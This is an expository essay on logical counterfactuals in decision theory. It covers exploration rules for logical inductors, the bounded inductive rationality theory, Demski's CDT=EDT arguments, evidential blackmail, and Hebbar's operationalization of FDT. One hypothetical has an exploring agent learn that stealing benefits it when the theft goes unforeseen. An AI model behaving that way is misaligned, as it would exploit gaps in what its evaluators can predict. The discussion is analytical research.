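The probabilistic version of the chicken rule uses the prices of a logical inductor. Benson-Tilsen had warned that a rule against probabilities of exactly zero might only raise them to an infinitesimal, so the threshold has to be a positive number ε, such as 0.01. Garrabrant has the agent for day n follow two instructions, in order, before it compares its conditional estimates:

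- If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, output 5.
- If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, output 10.

Unlike the proof-based rule, this one makes the agent take actions it would otherwise avoid. It is a form of epsilon-exploration, where an agent takes each action with some small probability to observe the results. The exploration is pseudorandom. If traders could predict which days the agent would explore, they could profit from the pattern, and prices would adjust until the pattern was gone.

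Exploration bankrupts the wealthy trader that kept the estimate for the ten-dollar bill near zero. When the agent explores by taking the ten, the trader's contracts on the ten are no longer void, and the trader loses almost the full value of each one. After enough losses, it can no longer hold the estimate down. The estimate for the ten rises to 1, compared with 0.5 for the five, and the agent starts taking the ten as its normal choice. Garrabrant states that the agent then takes the ten on all but a proportion ε of days. More precisely, the lower density of the days on which it takes the five is at most ε, so the running share of those days keeps returning to about ε or less.

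The trader would lose nothing by merely keeping the market's probability for the ten above ε. Garrabrant adds that this uncertainty would not be justified, because the agent would be giving a positive probability to something it never does.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it explored on every hundredth day, a wealthy trader could bet against the ten on the other ninety-nine and never have to pay. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat the occasion as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

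### The price of experiments

With the two bills, exploring 1% of the time costs an average of five cents per decision. The loss is much larger if one of the actions is ruinous. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.01 at each decision has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

In *density zero exploration*, an idea of Garrabrant's described in a 2017 post, the rate of exploration falls toward zero, but not too fast. If the agent explores with probability 1/2^n on day n, the expected total number of experiments is only 1, and a wealthy trader can survive them. With probability 1/n, the expected total is infinite, although only about 14 experiments are expected in the first million days. The trader eventually goes broke, while the share of days spent exploring approaches zero.

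The trader could still limit its bets to days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the probabilities of exploration again add up to only 1. The post therefore spreads extra exploration over every set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. Even this may fail if the agent learns only much later whether it explored, according to *a difficulty with density zero exploration*. A trader that bets against exploration might then run up unlimited debts before its bets pay off, so the market is not guaranteed to price exploration correctly.

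No exploration schedule helps with an action that destroys all value forever, because the agent must never take that action, and the wealthy trader is sure to go broke only if the agent takes every action infinitely often. *Musings on Exploration* gives examples of actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward near the ground. It predicts that a maturing agent will delete its exploration step and experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. But such an agent might never experiment if it starts out convinced that any departure from its routine leads to disaster, and that conviction would then be a spurious counterfactual.

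According to the post, rare experiments also give poor estimates. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the joint probability of the action and a result becomes an error of 0.1 in the conditional probability.

An agent might avoid the danger by learning from experiments it does not carry out itself. A comment on the post suggests that a large agent could simulate smaller agents of the same kind and learn from their exploration. In a version that Garrabrant discusses, the agent has a private sequence of random bits and explores only if an extremely unlikely sequence comes up. It learns by simulating worlds in which that sequence does come up. For this to work, the designer has to guarantee that the bits affect the world only through the agent's action, and that nobody else reacts to what happens in the simulated worlds. The agent then no longer gets its estimates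 from uncertainty alone. Garrabrant concludes that the designer has given it a causal counterfactual, because conditioning on the bits amounts to changing the action directly.

### What an experiment measures

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code, or is an excellent judge of character, and wants a guard who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. The agent will then learn from its experiments that stealing benefits it. But if it therefore starts stealing routinely, it won't get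 the job.

The agent has accurate data and sound circuits, unlike the agent that went right because of a cosmic ray. Its problem is that the interviewer responds to the kind of agent it is, which an occasional random theft does not change.

Garrabrant finds the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Even if the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent cannot foresee its random defections, so it cooperates in those rounds and the agent gains by defecting. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

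### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. An accurate predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more. But agents who take only the closed box usually get the $1 million.

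Garrabrant's version keeps the outputs 5 and 10 and uses the logical inductor itself as the predictor. The utility on day n is

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent gains a little by outputting 10 and much more if the market expects it to output 5. In thousandths, the payoffs are:

| Market's probability that the agent outputs 5 | If it outputs 5 | If it outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
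| 0.50 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

With ε at 0.01, an agent that normally outputs 5 earns 104 on most days and one that normally outputs 10 earns 11, yet the exploring agent settles on 10.

1. The agent can look up the market's probability, so it treats this number as a constant when it compares the two outputs.
2. The market does not know when the agent will explore, so its probability is no different on the days when the agent does.
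3. If the agent normally outputs 5, its rare outputs of 10 earn 109 instead of 104. It learns that 10 is better and switches.
4. The market then learns to expect 10. When the agent explores by outputting 5, it earns 6 instead of 11, so it has no reason to switch back.

The agent's normal behavior determines which row it is in, but its experiments only let it compare outputs within a row. A causal decision theorist could still defend the agent, since the market's probability is fixed before the agent acts and 10 pays more in every row. To discover that it would do better in the top row, the agent would have to ask what would happen if its decision rule normally gave the output 5. An agent using functional decision theory asks this question, which exploration does not answer.

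Garrabrant notes that a much more powerful predictor would remove this difficulty. If the predictor could foresee every experiment, the agent would earn 105 when it explored by outputting 5 and only 10 when it explored by outputting 10, so it would learn to output 5. Exploration solves the plain five-and-ten problem because it is unpredictable, but it misleads the agent here for the same reason.

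### Observations that never occur

A perfect predictor causes a different problem. The 2019 post *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Demski later disowned the post's direction but still endorsed most of its observations. In this version, the small box contains $100. The predictor, Omega, runs a perfect simulation of the agent facing this box and a large box containing $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega gives the real agent the same two full boxes. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty.

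A real agent therefore never takes both boxes after seeing that the large one is full, because Omega would have left the large box empty if the agent were going to do that. This is true even if the agent explores at random, because a perfect simulation includes the exploration.

Suppose that the agent uses a logical inductor and explores pseudorandomly. Every time it sees a full large box, it takes only that box, so it becomes nearly certain that it always will. It has no evidence about what would happen if it took both, and its estimate depends on which trader starts out rich:

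- If a wealthy trader bets that taking both would be catastrophic, the agent takes one box, both in the simulation and in reality. It usually gets $1,000.
- If a wealthy trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the simulated agent takes both. The real agent sees a full large box only on rounds when it is about to explore by taking one, and otherwise has to make do with the $100.

Neither trader ever has to pay out on its bets. The two agents differ only in their inductors' starting wealth, but with exploration at 1%, the first averages about $990 a round and the second about $110. The second agent is nearly certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, although its code would usually make it take both.

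Under the probabilistic chicken rule, an agent avoids any action it is too sure it will take. An agent that sees a full box and is certain it will take only one box would therefore have to take both. Demski doubts that this certainty is a good reason to take both.

Demski also suggests that better estimates might come from two facts the agent can learn. It can compute what its code would do on seeing a full box, and it can observe that the large box is empty on rounds when the code would take both boxes. A logical inductor learns both facts, but the decision procedure does not use them to evaluate taking both boxes, and Demski had no working algorithm that did.

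### Promises that the agent has to test

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer make testing part of the definition of rationality. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent does not choose.

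A hypothesis recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking options that it recommends, and the hypothesis must do badly. Its record, the sum of rewards minus promises over all its tests, has to fall without limit on the occasions when the agent rejects it.

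Suppose the five is worth 0.5, the ten is worth 1, and a hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. Every test yields exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, so it must take the ten nearly every time. A wealthy trader could not prevent this, because a hypothesis can make promises only about the option it recommends and so cannot bet that another option would turn out badly.

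Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist and need only slightly more computing power than the hypotheses they consider. In their construction, the hypotheses compete in an auction before each decision. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance at each decision, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i at decision n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid enough to be tested again. But the total allowance paid out per decision falls toward zero, much as in density zero exploration.

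The main guarantee is that if some option yields a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient hypothesis can identify both the option and L, then a BRIA's average reward is at least L in the long run. A similar result holds for rewards that are fixed but unpredictable. For example, if remote binary digits of pi are as unpredictable as they seem, a BRIA learns to prefer a sure reward of 0.6 to a bet that yields 1 if such a digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0.

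The guarantee also covers a problem in which an agent that knew every option's value would contradict itself. The first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the program chooses, the other has the higher value. A BRIA learns to choose the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the BRIA chooses it.

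Much of learning theory instead judges an agent by its regret, the difference between what it received and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that is certain to choose option 1 receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that is certain to choose option 2 receives 0.25 and has no regret. Minimizing regret therefore means choosing the policy that earns less, because that policy also reduces what the other option would have paid.

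They also do not require random exploration. Access to randomness independent of the environment would make low regret achievable, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But in Garrabrant's version, their main guarantee leads them to output 10 if the hypotheses can look up the market's probability. A hypothesis can then recommend 10 and promise (10 + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000, which is the reward for outputting 10. Since the reward for outputting 5 is always lower than this promise, a BRIA can match the promise on average only by outputting 10 nearly all the time. It learns which output is better given the market's probability, but never learns that its reward would be higher if the market gave 5 a high probability.

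The criterion allows many outcomes in games. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about its current reward. More generally, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

The theory's definitions avoid counterfactuals, since neither condition mentions the reward an untaken option would have given. In practice, the agent relies on tests instead. To turn down an attractive promise, it needs evidence that the promise is false, which it gets by accepting similar promises in other decisions. This works only over a long sequence of decisions, and a BRIA can behave badly for any finite period. It also has to keep testing hypotheses that promise too much, even if they recommend something ruinous. It cannot test what happens when it takes both full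 boxes from a perfect predictor.

### Learning about policies and about oneself

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to these difficulties. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in environments that respond to an agent's policy, agents that learn a value for each action can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best given that the agent follows it. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, normally outputting 5 yields about nine times as much as normally outputting 10, but only the latter is ratifiable. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies by the worst expected reward its hypotheses allow. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but it starts with a model of the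 type of environment it is in.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions along with their observations and choose by evidential reasoning, which is how two of them can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The paper proves that the agents' predictions converge to the truth if their hypotheses include the actual universe, with the agent in it.

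This condition is hard to meet. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies variants of AIXI that model their own actions in the same way as their observations. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. It is harder to compute than any of those environments, so its hypotheses do not include the process that produces its actions. The paper reports that it is hard to prove anything useful about how well such an agent predicts itself, and analyzes the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the actions.

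## The case that conditioning is enough

The cosmic ray and Troll Bridge examples show that a conditional estimate can differ from what would happen if an agent chose the action. A defender of step 3 can accept this and still hold that the agent should choose by the conditional estimate. Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory (UDT), holds a similar view. Demski spent about two years arguing that an agent's counterfactual and conditional estimates should agree.

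### Conditioning on what a program outputs

In Dai's version of UDT, an agent evaluates an action or policy Y by conditioning on the statement "source code X outputs Y", where X is its own code. Dai considered letting the agent condition on "I do Y" instead, with "I" as a basic term, but thought this would cause many problems. Statements about what X outputs are ordinary mathematics, and all but one of them are false because X has only one output. The agent can condition on all of them only if it is logically uncertain, so Dai's version relies on steps 1 and 2 of the argument from uncertainty.

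Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives probability 0.3 to "X outputs 'cooperate'". Both players run X, so the agent gives probability 0.3 to mutual cooperation and 0.7 to mutual defection. Its expected payoff is 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so it cooperates.

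Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder opponent, which does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. An agent that reasons with a graph of logical dependencies needs a graph that shows this partial link, and they do not know how to construct such graphs in general. An agent that conditions needs only the figure of 80%:

EU(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

EU(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

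Dai's choice of statement also avoids the cosmic ray problem. A cosmic ray can change what the hardware does, but not what X outputs as a matter of mathematics. Supposing that X outputs "right" therefore gives the agent no reason to think it is damaged, and its estimate for the right path stays close to 10. This doesn't help if the agent suspects a bug, because a bug is part of X. It also doesn't help at Troll Bridge, where the agent has a proof about what follows if its code outputs "cross".

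Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), partly because it emphasizes causal-style graphs. Dai finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and knows of no compelling argument for handling logical counterfactuals with such graphs. Dai grants that the evidential version of UDT has unresolved problems and supports work on the alternative, but is not convinced that it will solve them. Demski tried to show that conditioning is right, whereas Dai's reasons only put the burden of proof on those who favor causal-style graphs.

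### When an action carries no news

Demski uses "CDT" to mean any rule that rates actions by counterfactuals, whether physical or logical. The claim that CDT equals EDT therefore covers counterfactuals in general. If it is true, an agent that conditions on its actions already has the right counterfactuals.

One argument that conditioning is enough uses Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. CDT evaluates an action by cutting the arrows into it, while EDT leaves the arrows in place and conditions on the action. The results can differ only if the action is evidence about some influence on it that the agent has not observed.

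The smoking lesion problem shows how self-knowledge can remove the difference. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer 1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Someone who conditions on her action expects a total of 109,000 if she smokes, with an 89.2% risk of cancer, and 892,000 if she abstains, with a 10.8% risk, so she abstains.

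Now suppose she notices a craving that only the lesion can produce. Her risk is 99% whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth 11,000 and abstaining 10,000. She smokes, as a follower of CDT would. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defense of EDT, where the "tickle" is the craving.

Demski's *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* generalizes the tickle defense. The agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε. It knows these probabilities, and nothing else influences which action it takes. A hidden cause can then affect the action only through the known probabilities, so the action gives the agent no further evidence about hidden causes. Cutting the causal arrows into the action therefore makes no difference, and CDT and EDT allow the same choices.

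This agreement has a price. Suppose the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma know that each defects with probability 0.99, and that they use separate random numbers. Learning that it has cooperated now tells an agent nothing about its copy:

EU(cooperate) = 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.02

EU(defect) = 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

Demski's agent defects, although Dai's agent cooperated with the same copy for the same payoffs. Dai's agent conditioned while it was still unsure what the code it shared with its copy would do, whereas Demski's agent conditions after it knows. So the rule "choose by the conditional estimate" must also specify how much the agent may know about itself when it conditions. Demski accepted the defection and thought cooperation should come from other methods, such as updateless reasoning and bargaining.

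### Betting against one's own counterfactuals

Demski's next argument was a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT* applies it to the Death in Damascus problem. An agent can stay in its city or run to another, and Death, a perfect predictor, waits wherever the agent will be. An agent that treats Death's location as fixed while considering different locations for itself expects to survive half the time.

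As part of its choice, the agent may pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It values the bet at 1.5, so it accepts. After acting, it returns to its ordinary probabilities, which give it no chance of surviving, so it sells the bet for 0.5 and loses 0.5 overall. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) likewise describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book.

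Demski later gave a general version. Let C and E be the agent's counterfactual and conditional estimates of the utility of an action a, and suppose that C is higher than E. A bookmaker offers the agent a contract. If the agent does a, the contract pays C minus the utility the agent actually gets. Otherwise the contract is void.

1. Before deciding, the agent values the contract at P(a) × (C − E). This is positive, so the agent will buy at some low enough price, 2d.
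2. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d.
3. If the agent considers doing a, it expects a utility of C, so the contract seems to be worth C − C = 0. If it considers doing anything else, the contract is void.
4. The agent therefore sells whichever action it chooses, and loses d.

If E is higher than C, a contract with the signs reversed has the same effect. Demski argues that the agent can't justify the sale by saying it has learned something since it bought, because it makes no new observation between the two offers. Even if it did, an agent that can foresee selling at a loss in every case should not have bought.

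The argument is weaker in the cosmic ray example. The agent goes right with probability 0.000101, and it values going right at 10 if it chooses to, but at −98.9 by conditioning. The contract is worth about 0.011 to the agent, so it might buy it for 0.01 and later sell it for 0.005. But nearly all the contract's value comes from cases in which a damaged agent goes right, and a damaged agent may not sell. If the damaged agent keeps the contract, it collects 110, which gives the agent an average gain of about 0.006 per decision.

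One reader raised a similar objection about agents that explore at random. Demski replied that a decision theory is supposed to advise every agent, including one that explores, and that CDT still advises this agent to accept the losing trades. This reply criticizes the advice but does not show that the agent will lose money. The Dutch book is most convincing when the agent is unsure of its action only because it has not finished thinking.

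### Expectations that experience should correct

Demski considered an argument about learning closest to the real reason for the view. Supposing something true should lead to what actually happens. So an agent's counterfactual estimate for an action it does take should not keep differing predictably from the results. If it does, the agent should correct the estimate.

Demski describes a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing its own. The agent always gets 0, but the other move would always have given it 1. An agent that relies on such counterfactuals ends up choosing whichever move it least expects of itself, and it values each move at 1/2. If it can also take a sure 1/4 instead of playing, it will keep playing and getting 0. An agent that conditions expects 0 from playing, so it takes the 1/4.

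The correction clearly helps here. In the cosmic ray case, it would do harm if the agent counted every right turn as its own action. Those turns average −98.9, so the agent would wrongly lower its accurate estimate of 10 for a deliberate right turn. Before applying the principle, the agent has to decide which past events show what its choice leads to. Conditioning on the output of its code is one way to decide this, but records of what its body did are not enough.

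### Why Demski gave up the view

All three arguments assume that the action has a positive probability. The Bayes-net proof requires a probability of at least ε. The bookmaker's profit cannot exceed P(a) × (C − E), which approaches zero as P(a) does. And an agent cannot correct its estimate for an action it never takes. Demski had supported the assumption with random exploration and the idea that an agent could hardly know itself well enough to rule out an action before deciding.

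*CDT=EDT=UDT*, from January 2019, abandons the view because this assumption fails when a perfect predictor fills transparent boxes. In that case, the agent can't learn what would happen if it took two full boxes, either by conditioning or by exploring. The natural remedy is for the agent to allow that it may be inside the predictor's simulation. Demski then saw no reason to allow such doubts only when an action has probability zero, and so reconsidered the ordinary cases too.

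The Bayes-net argument had ruled out these doubts from the start, because an agent in that framework treats whatever it observes as true. The Dutch book relied on a conflict between what the agent wants before a decision and what it wants while making it. But agents following EDT can have such conflicts too, so requiring consistency favors UDT instead. Demski was unsure how the learning argument would carry over. Demski had also been wrong to blame a lack of updateless reasoning whenever conditioning did badly, because this protected the simple account of counterfactuals from any counterexample.

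The post proposed that CDT, EDT and UDT would all agree if agents reasoned properly about which copy of themselves they might be. Dai objected with the example of a driver who comes to two identical exits and cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should never leave. But a driver who follows the proposed form of CDT and expects to leave at every exit will reason that driving on now means leaving at the next one, for 0 instead of 1, and so will leave at the first. UDT avoids this mistake because it compares whole policies. Demski accepted the correction and later dropped the proposal.

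Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) still uses the Dutch book to argue that counterfactual estimates should equal conditional ones in real situations. Since Troll Bridge rules out calculating counterfactual estimates from conditional ones, the agent needs separate counterfactual beliefs and rules that make them come to match its conditional beliefs.

Finding those rules is difficult. Suppose a small box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in a big box if it expects the agent to take only the big box. The agent does so and gets $10. If it believes that the contents do not depend on its choice, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11, and nothing tests this. A conditional bet on the result of taking both would be void, but a bet on what would have happened stays open, and anyone who bet on the correct figure of $1 probably loses the money. Demski had ideas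 for preventing this but no finished construction. Even a successful construction would not justify step 4, because the agent would be using an account of counterfactuals that goes beyond conditioning.

### Evidential blackmail

The hardest case for step 3 is what Soares and Fallenstein call the evidential blackmail problem, also known as XOR blackmail. It involves no zero probabilities, faulty hardware or misleading proofs. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the system's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message.

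The researcher sends the message if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money. In millions of dollars, the losses are:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses 100 | Gets no message, loses 150 | 100.2 |
| An agent that would refuse | Gets no message, loses 0 | Gets the message, loses 150 | 0.6 |

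Suppose the agent has not worked out what its code does and thinks it equally likely to be either kind. Receiving the message raises its probability that it will pay to 0.996. Refusal still has probability 0.004, so both conditional estimates are well defined. Given the message and payment, there is no scandal and the agent loses 100. Given the message and refusal, there is a scandal and it loses 150. An agent that decides by conditioning on its action therefore pays.

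Soares and Fallenstein call this reasoning flawed, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal has happened. Paying adds $100 million to a $150 million loss if there is a scandal, and wastes $100 million if there isn't. Since the researcher knows that the agent would pay, the agent gets the demand in the 99.6% of cases where nothing is wrong. The agent is paying $100 million for the good news that there is no scandal, which fits the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

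Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's charge but not with his use of Newcomb's problem to support it, because FDT and some other rivals of EDT also favor taking one box there. Blackmail better distinguishes EDT from these rivals. An FDT agent takes one box because the prediction depends on its decision function, but it does not suppose that a scandal also depends on that function.

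The tickle defense doesn't help here, because the payment and the scandal have no hidden common cause that the agent could discover by examining its own inclinations. They are unrelated until the message links them. Demski came to regard the problem as a counterexample in spirit to the Bayes-net argument, though that argument's framework could not represent it. The learning argument doesn't help either because, as Demski observed, the agent that pays and the agent that refuses both correctly forecast the results of their actions. An agent that pays a thousand such demands will find each time that there was no scandal.

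### Replies for the evidentialist

An evidentialist can begin by disputing the critics' comparison. Among agents that have received the message, those that pay lose 100 and those that refuse lose 150. The critics' averages of 100.2 and 0.6 include agents that never received it, and an agent holding the message knows that it isn't one of those. Both comparisons are accurate, so pointing out who ends up richer does not settle which one to use.

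A comment on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* defends EDT differently, arguing that blackmail is a kind of attack and that losing to an attacker does not refute EDT, because someone could target the followers of any decision theory. The comment adds that ransomware victims often pay and think themselves better off. But an ordinary ransom buys something, such as the return of files, while this payment does not prevent a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between punishing agents for how they decide, which is unfair, and responding to what they are predicted to do, which is not. The researcher does the second, since he or she cares only whether the agent would pay.

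Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, gives a reply that changes the recommendation. If the researcher predicts the agent by simulating it, an agent reading the message cannot tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. The simulated agent's answer helps determine whether the researcher sends the real message. An agent that takes this into account reasons more like an updateless one, because it no longer assumes it knows which one it is. On one way of dividing its probability among its copies, its estimates equal the averages in the table, and it refuses. But the reply depends on the method of prediction. If the researcher had instead proved a theorem about the agent's source code, there might be no simulation.

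Dai's version of UDT reaches the same result without a simulation. The agent conditions on "source code X has the policy of paying" and "source code X has the policy of refusing", using the probabilities it had before the message came. At that point, neither policy is evidence about the scandal. The estimated loss is 100.2 given the policy of paying and 0.6 given the policy of refusing, so the agent adopts the policy of refusing and keeps to it when the message arrives. This is the best answer a defender of conditioning has. On this account, the ordinary evidential agent goes wrong by conditioning on the message before it conditions on its choice.

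For the same reason, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists the problem under logical updatelessness rather than counterfactuals. But the agent reaches the answer by choosing a policy in advance, which a causal agent could also do. Before the message arrives, a causal agent would calculate the same average losses of 100.2 and 0.6. An agent that is still working things out must also decide which earlier state of its beliefs to use, because a logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities and UDT needs a fixed starting point.

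Better probabilities would not end the dispute over the message. If a perfect theory of logical uncertainty moved the agent's initial probability of paying from 0.5 to 0.01 or 0.99, the agent would still estimate losses of 100 and 150 after the message, and the two policies would still cost 100.2 and 0.6 on average. Evidentialists, causalists and defenders of FDT and UDT can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether an agent should be guided by what its payment is evidence for, what the payment causes, or what depends on its decision function or policy.

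## Building counterfactuals from earlier ignorance

Dai's version of UDT refuses the blackmail demand because it chooses with the probabilities it had before the message came. Other writers hope to go further and construct logical counterfactuals from what an agent believed before it knew the relevant facts. They accept that an agent needs these counterfactuals and that uncertainty about its own action does not supply them.

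The most explicit attempt to build counterfactuals from earlier ignorance is *Operationalizing FDT*, which Hebbar published in March 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares had assumed that the agent is given a graph of which facts depend on which. Hebbar tries to explain where the graph comes from and how the agent should use it.

### Forgetting what depends on the choice

Causal decision theory uses the do-operator to cut the arrows into an action before conditioning on it. A causal agent does not need to forget anything, because its action affects only the future, which it has not observed.

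In a graph of logical facts, an agent may already have observed something that depends on its choice. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a predictor rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if it expects the traveller to pay after reaching town. The graph therefore has an arrow from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town", and the traveller already knows they are in town when they decide whether to pay.

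In this version, the payoffs are still 1,000 for the rescue and 1 for the payment, but the predictor is right only 99% of the time. A traveller who knows they are in town values refusing at 1,000 and paying at 999, and so refuses. A traveller who forgets this expects to be rescued only 1% of the time if they refuse, for an average of 10, and 99% of the time if they pay, for an average of about 989, and so pays. If the predictor is perfect, a traveller who keeps the observation cannot even estimate the value of refusing, because "I am in town and my algorithm refuses" has probability zero, which makes the estimate 0/0.

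A logical do-operator can therefore differ in whether it cuts the incoming links and in whether it forgets downstream facts, meaning those that depend on the action:

| | Keep knowledge of downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the action | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| Leave the links in place | Option 3: refuses | Option 4: pays |

Option 3 is ordinary evidential decision theory. Under Options 1 and 3, the traveller pays only because they committed to it earlier or reason as if they had.

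Hebbar is unsure whether Option 2 or Option 4 is better. They lead to different actions in a logical version of the blackmail problem, in which an agent finds a proof early in its life that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to prevent its death. Under Option 4 the agent burns the money because doing so is evidence that it will live, while under Option 2 it keeps the money. Hebbar also doubts that an agent could be in this position. In Hebbar's version of FDT, agents never update on observations, so the agent could not have learned the statement from a message. It is also hard to see how the agent could have deduced the statement if neither fact depends on the other.

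### Reading logical causes off probabilities

Hebbar thinks that some logical facts cause others in a recognizable sense. In Newcomb's problem, "my algorithm takes one box" causes "the predictor fills the box", not the reverse. The direction is supposed to come from patterns of independence, as it does for physical causes.

*A simple rule for causation*, which Hebbar posted a few weeks earlier, explains how. If something is related to A but independent of B, then A does not cause B. Someone's laziness on a given day affects whether they carry an umbrella but has nothing to do with rain, so carrying an umbrella does not cause rain. In the other direction, it is hard to think of anything related to rain but unrelated to umbrellas, and each failed search for an example makes it more likely that rain causes people to carry them. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor can afford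 to fill the box is related to the box's contents but not to the agent's output, so the contents do not cause the output.

The rule has exceptions. A thermostat's voltage affects the later temperature of a room. But if the thermostat works perfectly, the earlier temperature is related to the voltage and independent of the later temperature, so the rule wrongly implies that the voltage has no effect. This exception seems important for decision theory, because an agent that steers toward a goal is also a control system. The rule can also fail if every measurable cause of A also causes B. And several graphs can fit the same independences, as with the covered coin, where the probabilities did not determine whether to hold the coin or the match fixed. Hebbar expects real graphs to contain enough other variables to settle most such cases.

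All of this requires an agent that does not yet know the facts. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to "I take one box", 0.5 to "the box is full", and 0.49 to both being true. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent can see that they are related. Once it has proved both, all three probabilities are 1. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the two facts now pass the test for independence, as would any two facts the agent is certain of.

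Hebbar acknowledges that to infer logical causes from probabilities, the agent needs some way to forget logical facts or return to a time before it knew them, and that a reasonable model of the world may not provide one. Logical uncertainty therefore has a different role here than in the argument from uncertainty. It helps the agent find the graph, but the agent must then forget some facts, and under Option 2 cut some links, before it conditions on anything.

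### Where the ignorance could come from

An agent might restore an earlier state of its world model, or erase the arguments that led it to a conclusion. Hebbar has no specific method for doing this and expects that a practical one might be makeshift.

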